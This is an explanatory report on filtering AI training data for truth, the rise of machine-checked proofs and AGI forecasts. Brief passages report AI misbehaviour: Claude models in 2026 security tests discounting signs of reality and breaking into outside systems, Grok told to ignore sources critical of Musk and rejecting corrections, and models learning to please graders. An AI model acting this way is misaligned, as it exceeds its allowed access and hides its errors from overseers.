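To test the selection, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each collection. The educational pages raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting academic papers and worse at predicting Reddit posts.

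### What the score measures

The instructions given to Llama awarded points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, resemblance to a textbook chapter, and easy-to-follow reasoning. They did not mention accuracy, evidence or sources. A coherent school lesson with exercises could earn all five points even if it taught that blue light causes bixonimania, an invented disease.

Llama might still have given such a lesson a lower score if it recognised the disease as invented, because the third point requires a page to be "appropriate for educational use". But Llama scored only the sample, and the small classifier could learn from those scores only what its simple formula could capture. The model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, warns that the classifier may favour "academic looking content" and judges each page without wider context. The classifier therefore could not detect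 that no medical textbook mentions the disease.

The classifier also reproduces Llama's scores only roughly. The card's results for 46,867 test pages imply that it kept 62% of the pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher, and that 24% of the pages it kept had scored below 3. The card's F1 of 82% looks better, but it seems to average the results for kept and dropped pages, and most pages are easy to drop. All these figures are calculated as if Llama's scores were correct.

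Pages that resemble textbooks are probably more accurate than the average web page, so the filter may well remove more falsehoods than truths. Penedo and colleagues tested for knowledge and reasoning, which gives only indirect evidence that the filter does this.

Removing copies is more closely related to truth, because copied reports are not independent evidence. The program compared sequences of five words. It had a 98.8% chance of catching two pages that were 85% similar, but by the same formula only about a 5% chance if they were 50% similar. A rumour retold in new words would therefore usually get through. The team also kept copies that appeared in different snapshots. Removing those too hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, the pages with no later copy contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the pages with copies. Being repeated over the years was therefore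 a sign of quality here, perhaps because spam sites don't last.

### Later filters

Developers have since extended the method to other material. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* applies it to PDF documents in 69 languages, using scores from a larger Qwen model. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label individual lines in 20,000 documents and trained a classifier to find low-quality lines elsewhere. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu and FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The FineMath classifier scores pages for clear logic and step-by-step solutions, but a solution that consistently applied the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c could look as clear as a correct one.

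*PretrainRL (2026)*, by researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere, does target truth. A model may give a common falsehood a high probability and a rarely stated fact a low one. The method searches for such falsehoods and trains the model to make them less probable, which leaves more probability for the fact. Models trained this way made fewer factual errors on three public tests. But identifying which probable answers are false requires a reference for the correct ones, so the method works best for facts that somebody has already established.

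A more general filter would have to check claims directly. Writing for Econlib in 2023, the retired engineer Richard Fulmer proposed that ChatGPT vet its own input by weighing sources, looking for confirmation and rejecting whatever breaks basic rules. Some of his examples, such as a perpetual motion machine, are easy to reject. A harder one is the claim that women earn 75% of what men earn for the same jobs. He would have the filter doubt it because, if that were true, employers could save money by hiring only women. This argument relies on economic theory, and a filter that used it would delete data that might show the theory is wrong.

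Developers also use models to rephrase pages. A model that has to preserve a page's meaning will improve the prose but keep any false claims. To correct those claims, it must be able to distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Musk's plan for Grok

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that a new version of Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", "adding missing information and deleting errors". His company xAI would then retrain the model on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*). Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data had learned "far too much garbage". He also asked users of his social network X to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

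Gary Marcus, who had doubted in 2018 that software could soon detect fake news, compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of rewriting history to fit his own beliefs. The Decoder raised a similar concern, noting that in February 2025 an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said nobody had authorised the change and reversed it. These objections are about who decides what counts as an error, so they would apply even if Grok were very good at judging evidence.

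It is unclear whether xAI has retrained a model on a rewritten corpus. The company has published a rewritten encyclopaedia, Grokipedia, which gives some idea of how well Grok can correct existing text.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of them and compared them with Wikipedia. Fifty-six percent of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these articles were very similar to the originals. Some articles without a notice also contained copied text, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

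Where Grok chose more of its own sources, the quality fell:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without a Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
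| Citations to sites with high scores from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Four of these rows use Wikipedia's own list, which favours Wikipedia, but the outside ratings show the same pattern. A check in September 2026 for *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic sources than Wikipedia in 88% of 200 articles on core topics.

An article with poor sources can still be accurate, and the evidence on accuracy itself comes from much smaller checks. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read the entry about himself. It was labeled "fact-checked by Grok", but he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, only seven of which seemed to be pure inventions. Wikipedia's 700-word entry had none. This comparison covers only one article, though a separate Grokipedia entry had also merged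 him with a baseball player of the same name. Adair found that Grok was good at finding details that Wikipedia lacked.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry about her in which Grok stated as fact that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this is false. The entry cited a commentator who had made the accusation, and a claim record would have attributed it to him.

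*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 US politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most conservative politicians read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, and those of the most liberal politicians read as more liberal, so its slant is not simply a tilt to the right. The biographies of Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political committee showed no extra bias.

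Grokipedia also let Grok correct its own work. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of all edit requests. An AI also reviewed the requests. According to Hardwareluxx's *Studien zeigen*, the German broadcaster NDR found that this process sometimes removed invented claims quickly. But on politically or scientifically sensitive subjects, Grok rejected many suggestions from readers and dismissed established media as "mainstream". Once a model has rated a source as unreliable, it can use that rating to reject evidence that the rating is wrong.

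The automated accounts stopped in stages in March and April 2026, and then the reviews stopped too. DiResta and Robertson discovered the halt in August and described it in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026). Readers had reported the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public in June, but the SpaceX article did not change. Updates resumed in late September.

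### How a model can entrench its errors

A model that filters its own data will tend to keep whatever agrees with it. Suppose the web has 100 pages on each of 100 yes-or-no questions. On 90 questions most pages are right and so is the model, while on the other ten it has learned a popular misconception. It now deletes every page that contradicts its view:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
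|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 questions it has right | 80 true pages, 20 false | 80 true, 0 false |
| Each of the 10 questions it has wrong | 30 true pages, 70 false | 0 true, 70 false |
| Share of all pages that are true | 75% | 91% |

The data is now much more accurate on average, and a developer who checked random pages would be pleased. But the filter has removed all 300 pages that could have corrected the model's mistakes. The next model will learn those mistakes more firmly, and running the filter again won't help. Rewriting could be worse than deleting, because the model would also produce new pages that repeat the misconception and make it consistent with the rest of the data. Models find coherent falsehoods the hardest to reject.

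The loop can run through other companies' models too. Muntinga (2026), in *Guardian research*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drew on Grokipedia nine times in answering more than a dozen questions from the Guardian. It repeated some false details about the historian Richard Evans. If a later model trains on such answers, it may treat Grokipedia and ChatGPT as two sources that agree.

However, a model's judgement of its own data can sometimes help. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two ways of removing doubtful claims from fine-tuning text. One filter checked each claim against outside documents, and the other used the model's internal signals of how confident it was in the claim. The internally filtered text contained more claims that the documents didn't support, but models trained on it wrote more factual answers when checked against the same kind of documents.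 A likely reason is that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned also teaches it to guess. The internal filter would avoid that, but it can't correct mistakes the model is confident about.

Researchers have found a different kind of damage from repeated training on model-written text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the last one's output, rare content disappears first and the text eventually degenerates. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided this collapse when developers kept the original human text and added the generated text to it. The harm therefore depends largely on whether model-written data replaces the originals, as Musk's plan implies.

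### Checks from outside the model

A check can catch a model's mistakes if it makes different ones. Suppose a second model reviews the verdicts in the example above and is also wrong on ten of the 100 questions. If its mistakes are independent, the two models will share only about one, and their disagreement will expose the other nine. If both learned from the same web pages and share eight mistakes, the review will expose only two. Checking the data with another language model therefore helps less than it seems to, even if that model is just as accurate.

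Developers can check a model's judgments against human ratings. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used such ratings to choose which models should judge web pages, although the people rated educational value, not truth. The exam scores for FineWeb-Edu are another outside check, because people wrote the answers independently of Llama. The scores showed that the selection as a whole was useful, but not which of its billions of verdicts were wrong. A formal proof or a program test can check a single item, so a developer can safely train on a model's own solutions once they pass.

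Measurements can do the same for some claims about the physical world. In early December 2026, xAI had not yet released its next model, Grok 5, and Musk planned to train it on everything SpaceX had recorded in 25 years, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If those records include engine tests, they could contradict a mistaken belief about engines, unless an earlier model has already "corrected" them. They would not help with a disputed biography. For that, a developer would do better to keep the conflicting pages, with their sources attached, than to let a model delete the ones it judges false.

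## What released systems do when answers can be checked and when they must be judged

Language models have advanced fastest on checkable tasks, where a mechanical procedure can confirm an answer. Formal proofs and program tests are the main examples. Judged tasks have no such procedure, so someone has to weigh evidence, as when a fact-checker decides whether developers rushed a vaccine. Many of the strongest results on checkable tasks come from laboratories' internal models, which the public cannot yet use.

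### Mathematics in late 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to a rule. Each solution took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was roughly 9%. According to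 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds it finds hard.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge also released a 17-million-line version of the proof for Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that a graduate student in physics announced a potentially fatal flaw the same day. Other people ran the code, which took hours, and a day later the organisations that maintain Lean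 and its main library declared their "full confidence" in the proof. By contrast, Anthropic notes that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1995, took months of careful work to verify.

### How a proof checker supplies an anchor

A proof in Lean goes through three steps:

1. Somebody translates the problem into a formal statement, using definitions that Lean can read.
2. The model writes a proof as code. Every step must follow from an axiom, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already checked.
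3. A small core program tests the steps. If one fails, it rejects the proof, and the model can try again.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it hardly matters if a model makes things up in such a system, because the checker catches every invalid proof. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and makes 500 attempts. On average it produces five valid proofs and 495 invalid ones. What the user ends up with depends on how somebody sorts them:

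| Method of sorting | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| A judge who is right 90% of the time | 4.5 | 49.5 | 8% |
| A proof checker | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Invalid proofs are so much more common than valid ones that they make up most of what a judge with 90% accuracy accepts. With a checker, even a model that is nearly always wrong can become a reliable source of theorems if it makes enough attempts.

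A checker also provides a standard independent of the sources, which reports alone lack. Lean checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a Fields medallist or a chatbot with a poor record, so nobody needs to estimate the source's reliability. The standard consists of the axioms and the core program, which people chose beforehand and anyone can inspect. Ordinary text about vaccines or elections has no comparable standard.

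Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old French student launched on 26 November 2026, illustrates this problem. Anyone can set a released AI agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to work on the site's open problems, and a proof checker decides which solutions count. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports 2,616 solutions by the following Monday, many to minor questions from a catalogue of number sequences. Some agents had produced valid proofs of formal statements that mistranslated the original problems.

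People still have to judge the translation, but this is often a much smaller job than judging the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but an expert can learn exactly what Lean has confirmed by reading the nine-line formal statement, which uses the Lean library's standard definition of the function.

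Most of the October results had no complete Lean proof at first. Leech and colleagues say 42% had one, or about 156 problems, while the Hindustan Times article counts 127. OpenAI later withdrew three papers and repaired the proofs in 14 others. Thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn papers came from the group without Lean proofs.

The same method is also used on software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before the property held. Such work used to be extremely slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built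 from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that the programs do what their users want, because nobody stated that formally.

A checker also cannot measure how much a result matters. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI is clearly contributing to more mathematical work, but that the value of its contributions is hard to quantify. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, which takes much longer than checking a proof in Lean.

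### Tracing unexplained numbers to their source

Working out where data came from usually takes judgment, because a reader has to weigh what people say about it. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model turned one such question into a calculation.

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to create and check digital signatures. Each curve came with a seed, a 160-bit number that a hash function scrambles to produce part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had picked them to create a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the best available story of the seeds' origin came from Jerry Solinas, who had worked at the NSA. He recalled that they came from a scrambled joke along the lines of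 "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words.

An Anthropic employee asked the model to find out how the NSA had made the seeds, without giving it any hints. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how it found the answer in less than half an hour:

1. The model assumed that the original programmer had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s. It wrote a program to compare 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds.
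2. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This is typical of lrand48, a generator in the C language's libraries, which produces numbers of only 31 bits. The pattern had a 1 in 5,810 chance of arising by accident.
3. The seeds of the best-known curves kept less information from each output. The model used lattice reduction, a method for recovering hidden numbers from partial data, to reconstruct the generator's internal state.
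4. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

The model recovered ten starting times, all between May 1997 and April 1998. By a rough calculation, the chance that an unrelated seed would match is 2⁻¹²¹, or about 4 in 10³⁷. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and each of the best-known curves uses one of the first 2¹³ candidates after its starting time, so the explanation allows about 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds.

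Readers don't have to trust the model to accept this result, because Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed it. Solinas's account was wrong, but a reader who judged only the source would probably have believed it, because he had been close to the events and had no obvious reason to invent a joke at his own expense.

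The discovery also makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. Cryptographers had described a way to plant one that needed 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, or 70 bits of freedom. Valsorda calculates that an NSA employee who could pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had barely 30 bits. It remains unclear why the original program skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked, including the 876th candidate in the run that produced the widely used curve P-256. The model also could not find the origin of one lesser-known curve's seed.

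According to Inc. Russia, the model at one point considered whether it was in a simulation, put the odds of a coincidence at about one in a million, and concluded that the result was real. By contrast, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that in some security tests in 2026, Claude models discounted signs that a supposed simulation was real and broke into outside systems.

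The seeds were an unusually favourable case because anyone can reproduce a random number generator's output exactly. There is no such exact check for a rumour that has passed through ten websites.

### Choosing the better research proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models' judgement in a field where AI developers have a strong interest in good answers. Models were given 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

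With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The model may have been little better than chance, but it was very probably worse than the human estimate. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. This suggests that models had not improved much at judging proposals while AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems, though the margin of error is too large to prove that newer models are worse.

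The human figure is a reminder that the labels are themselves judgements. Suppose that 77% is how often two equally good experts agree and that their mistakes are independent. Each expert must then be right with a probability *q* for which

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.87. A judge who was always right would therefore match a single expert's labels only 87% of the time. On a judged task, a model that surpassed the experts could look as if it were making mistakes, and nobody could settle the matter by running a program.

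### Fact-checking with web search

Fact-checking real claims is closer to the work that Full Fact and others doubted software could do. *FACT5* (2025) contains 150 real statements rated on a five-step scale of truthfulness, so a system has to recognise claims that are partly true. The accompanying program splits each statement into simpler claims, writes questions about them, searches the web and gives a reasoned verdict. With the small model Mistral-7B, the program cut the average squared error by 71.9% from that of the model alone, but that figure counts the best of three attempts, which a user who doesn't know the truth can't identify.

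*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek assessed more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The standard models did poorly, and versions that reasoned before answering did little better. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of those articles, the models' F1 scores rose by 233% on average, an increase that would take a score of 0.25 to 0.83.

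The models could read a fact-check and apply it. With web search, they had to find the right page and decide to rely on it, and they lost most of the benefit there. The summaries also contained the work of PolitiFact's journalists, so the high scores reflect how well models can pass on a human judgement, not how well they would judge a claim no journalist had examined.

The AVeriTeC competition, whose organisers include Andreas Vlachos, tests systems on real claims from fact-checking organisations and gives credit for a verdict only if the system has also found adequate evidence. The best of 21 entries in 2024 scored 63%. In 2025 the organisers allowed only openly available models that could run on a single processor and answer within a minute, and the winner scored 33%. The rule changes make the two scores hard to compare, but the gap shows how much performance depends on the computing power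 and time available for each claim.

The models in all these studies are at least a year old, and current ones probably do better. PolitiFact's obstacle may have little to do with general intelligence, since a search tool that ranked established fact-checks above other pages would have removed much of it. For new claims, however, someone still has to gather the evidence and decide what it supports.

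### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

A system that lacks evidence may have to get it by acting. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability with small games that come without instructions. The player must find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Astra achieved on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Both models have been released. The gap of about 30 points between Astra's scores shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score, although even 70.3% is a huge improvement on March.

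These results suggest that language models can do more than rearrange what they have read. A player who can't look up the rules of an unfamiliar game has to guess at them, test the guess, and drop it if the game responds unexpectedly. A person tests a doubtful claim the same way. But the game always gives immediate, accurate feedback. Somebody investigating a disputed medical treatment may wait years for a trial, and then has to judge whether the people who ran it made mistakes.

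### Learning after release

What a model works out during a game stays in its context and does not change its weights. Developers normally release a model with fixed weights and later replace it with a new version. In the meantime, products can search the web or save notes that the model reads in later conversations. These notes have an advantage for judging truth because they can record who made a claim. A user can also correct or delete a note, which is much easier than removing a falsehood from a model's weights.

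Some companies retrain released models quickly. Cursor, a code editor company, reported in September 2025 that it updated its suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This worked because the editor collects a clear response to every suggestion. But acceptance measures what programmers find useful at that moment, and they may accept code with a hidden fault.

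Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) went further in *Self-Adapting Language Models* by letting a model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and trained on them. The researchers asked it questions without showing it the passage and rewarded the notes that led to the most correct answers, so the model learned to write more useful ones. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on the passage with the improved notes. When the model learned many passages one after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

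The reward in this experiment depended on whether the model had learned what the passage said, so a passage about bixonimania would have received the same reward as one about measles. Since models absorb plausible falsehoods in training even when a warning labels them as false, a system that kept learning from the open web would need to decide what to accept before each update. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay without adequate protection of this kind. Twitter users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

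### Whether the two kinds of task are diverging

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

The way developers train models is a good reason to expect such a gap. A checker can mark millions of attempts consistently, however persuasive a wrong answer sounds, so a model can practise proofs and programs almost without limit. On judged tasks, people or other models do the marking, and a model may learn to give the answer its graders expect. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very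 good at anything people can definitely test. TASTE fits this pattern, since its scores did not visibly improve as the mathematics did.

One argument against a widening gap is that success on a checkable task can require a lot of judgement along the way. Lean could confirm the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could not help Alpöge and Claude choose which of many approaches deserved weeks of work. Alpöge credits Claude with some of the most surprising choices. If models learn to recognise promising ideas in mathematics, some of that skill may carry over to fields without a checker, though TASTE gives little evidence of this so far.

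The gap may also look wider than it is. Scores on judged tasks can stall because the human labels are inconsistent, as the 87% ceiling in the TASTE example illustrates. And 92 pairs of proposals are a small sample of open-ended work. Nobody can measure a trend in judgement as precisely as Lean allows in mathematics, so the evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence of fast progress on tasks with checkable answers.

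The boundary between answers that can be checked and answers that must be judged can move. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deduction to observation. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science are at one end, while physics still needs experiments to choose between theories that are equally consistent. An OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. But a field can move along the scale when somebody builds an instrument or finds a test. The origin of the NSA's seeds was a matter of hearsay for 25 years, until it could be checked with a program that anyone could run. Researchers could similarly test the proposals in TASTE by carrying out both projects in each pair and comparing the results, but each answer would take months of work.

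## Surveys, forecasts and expert arguments about when general AI will arrive

According to the common claim, general AI is still distant, and so is AI that can judge its own data. Experts' dates for the arrival of general AI span most of a century. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that it had arrived. At the other extreme, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116.

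### Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

That survey, the largest of its kind at the time, comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 15% of the people they contacted. They asked about general AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A group of 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone used the machines. The averaged forecasts reached 50% in these years, with two earlier surveys for comparison:

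| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task in 2047 should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The surveyed researchers nevertheless put the two milestones 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have made the milestone seem harder to reach. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have answered about when machines would be adopted, despite the wording.

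The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The 2047 figure combines the two with equal weight. It also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, though neither thinks the odds are even.

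In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. Even if they are right about scale alone, general AI could still arrive soon by other methods. Developers have since put much more effort into training models on checkable tasks, and it is debatable whether that counts as scaling up what existed in early 2025.

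A more recent set of dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The milestone was a commercially available system that does two things:

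- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports tend to drop the assumption, but it makes a difference. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast for the experts:

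| By the end of | Probability, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability passes 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The institute also asked what the panel would conclude in the future, and a system could exist for some time before most panellists acknowledged it. Such predictions are easy to misread. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error of this kind.

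This milestone excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person, so it is easier in those respects than the one Grace and colleagues used. The experts still gave it a later date, despite more than two further years of rapid progress. Its higher standard of quality may partly explain this, as may the choice of respondents, since economists and policy researchers think about different obstacles than machine learning researchers do. Because 2047 and 2050 are forecasts for different milestones, their closeness doesn't show that the two surveys agree.

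Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared what Anthropic staff and the American public expect of AI. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a separate survey of 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while the average for US workers was 28%.

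Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but staff expected faster progress. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought existing AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with no more than 2% of staff.

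Among Anthropic staff, 96% expected AI to handle at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of Americans who regularly used AI at work and 28% of those who had never used it. Familiarity with AI accounts for some of the difference. Staff can also see unreleased models, which might give them better information about the pace of progress. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the survey cannot separate these two explanations.

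### What counts as general AI

Huang made his announcement after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Chen, Belkin and their colleagues at the University of California San Diego had made the same claim about older models seven months earlier, but they did set a standard, based on conversation and expert performance. They noted that we don't require individual people to be perfect or to know everything.

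The AGI Society, which runs an annual research conference, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some measure conversation or academic skill. The Nilsson employment test is whether a system can do paid jobs, and the Wozniak coffee test is whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. The society found no generally accepted test. Astra had not taken several of the proposed tests, so for the imitation game the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

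Astra's results were also uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a computer-use test, 57.9% on a command-line test and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It did very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though the ARC Prize Foundation itself warns that a perfect score on that benchmark would not prove general intelligence.

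The society also distinguishes between individual systems, which the announcements blurred together. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only turned the proof into a form a computer could check, and verified it. A company may have one system that proves theorems, another that operates a browser and a third that folds laundry, but none of them would be general by itself.

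Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying at Davos in January 2026 that general AI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He said a system would have to invent a theory like general relativity, not just solve an equation, and create a new genre of art as Picasso did. It would also need the physical skills of elite athletes. No human meets this definition, because it combines the best abilities of many different people. Hassabis thought general AI was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036.

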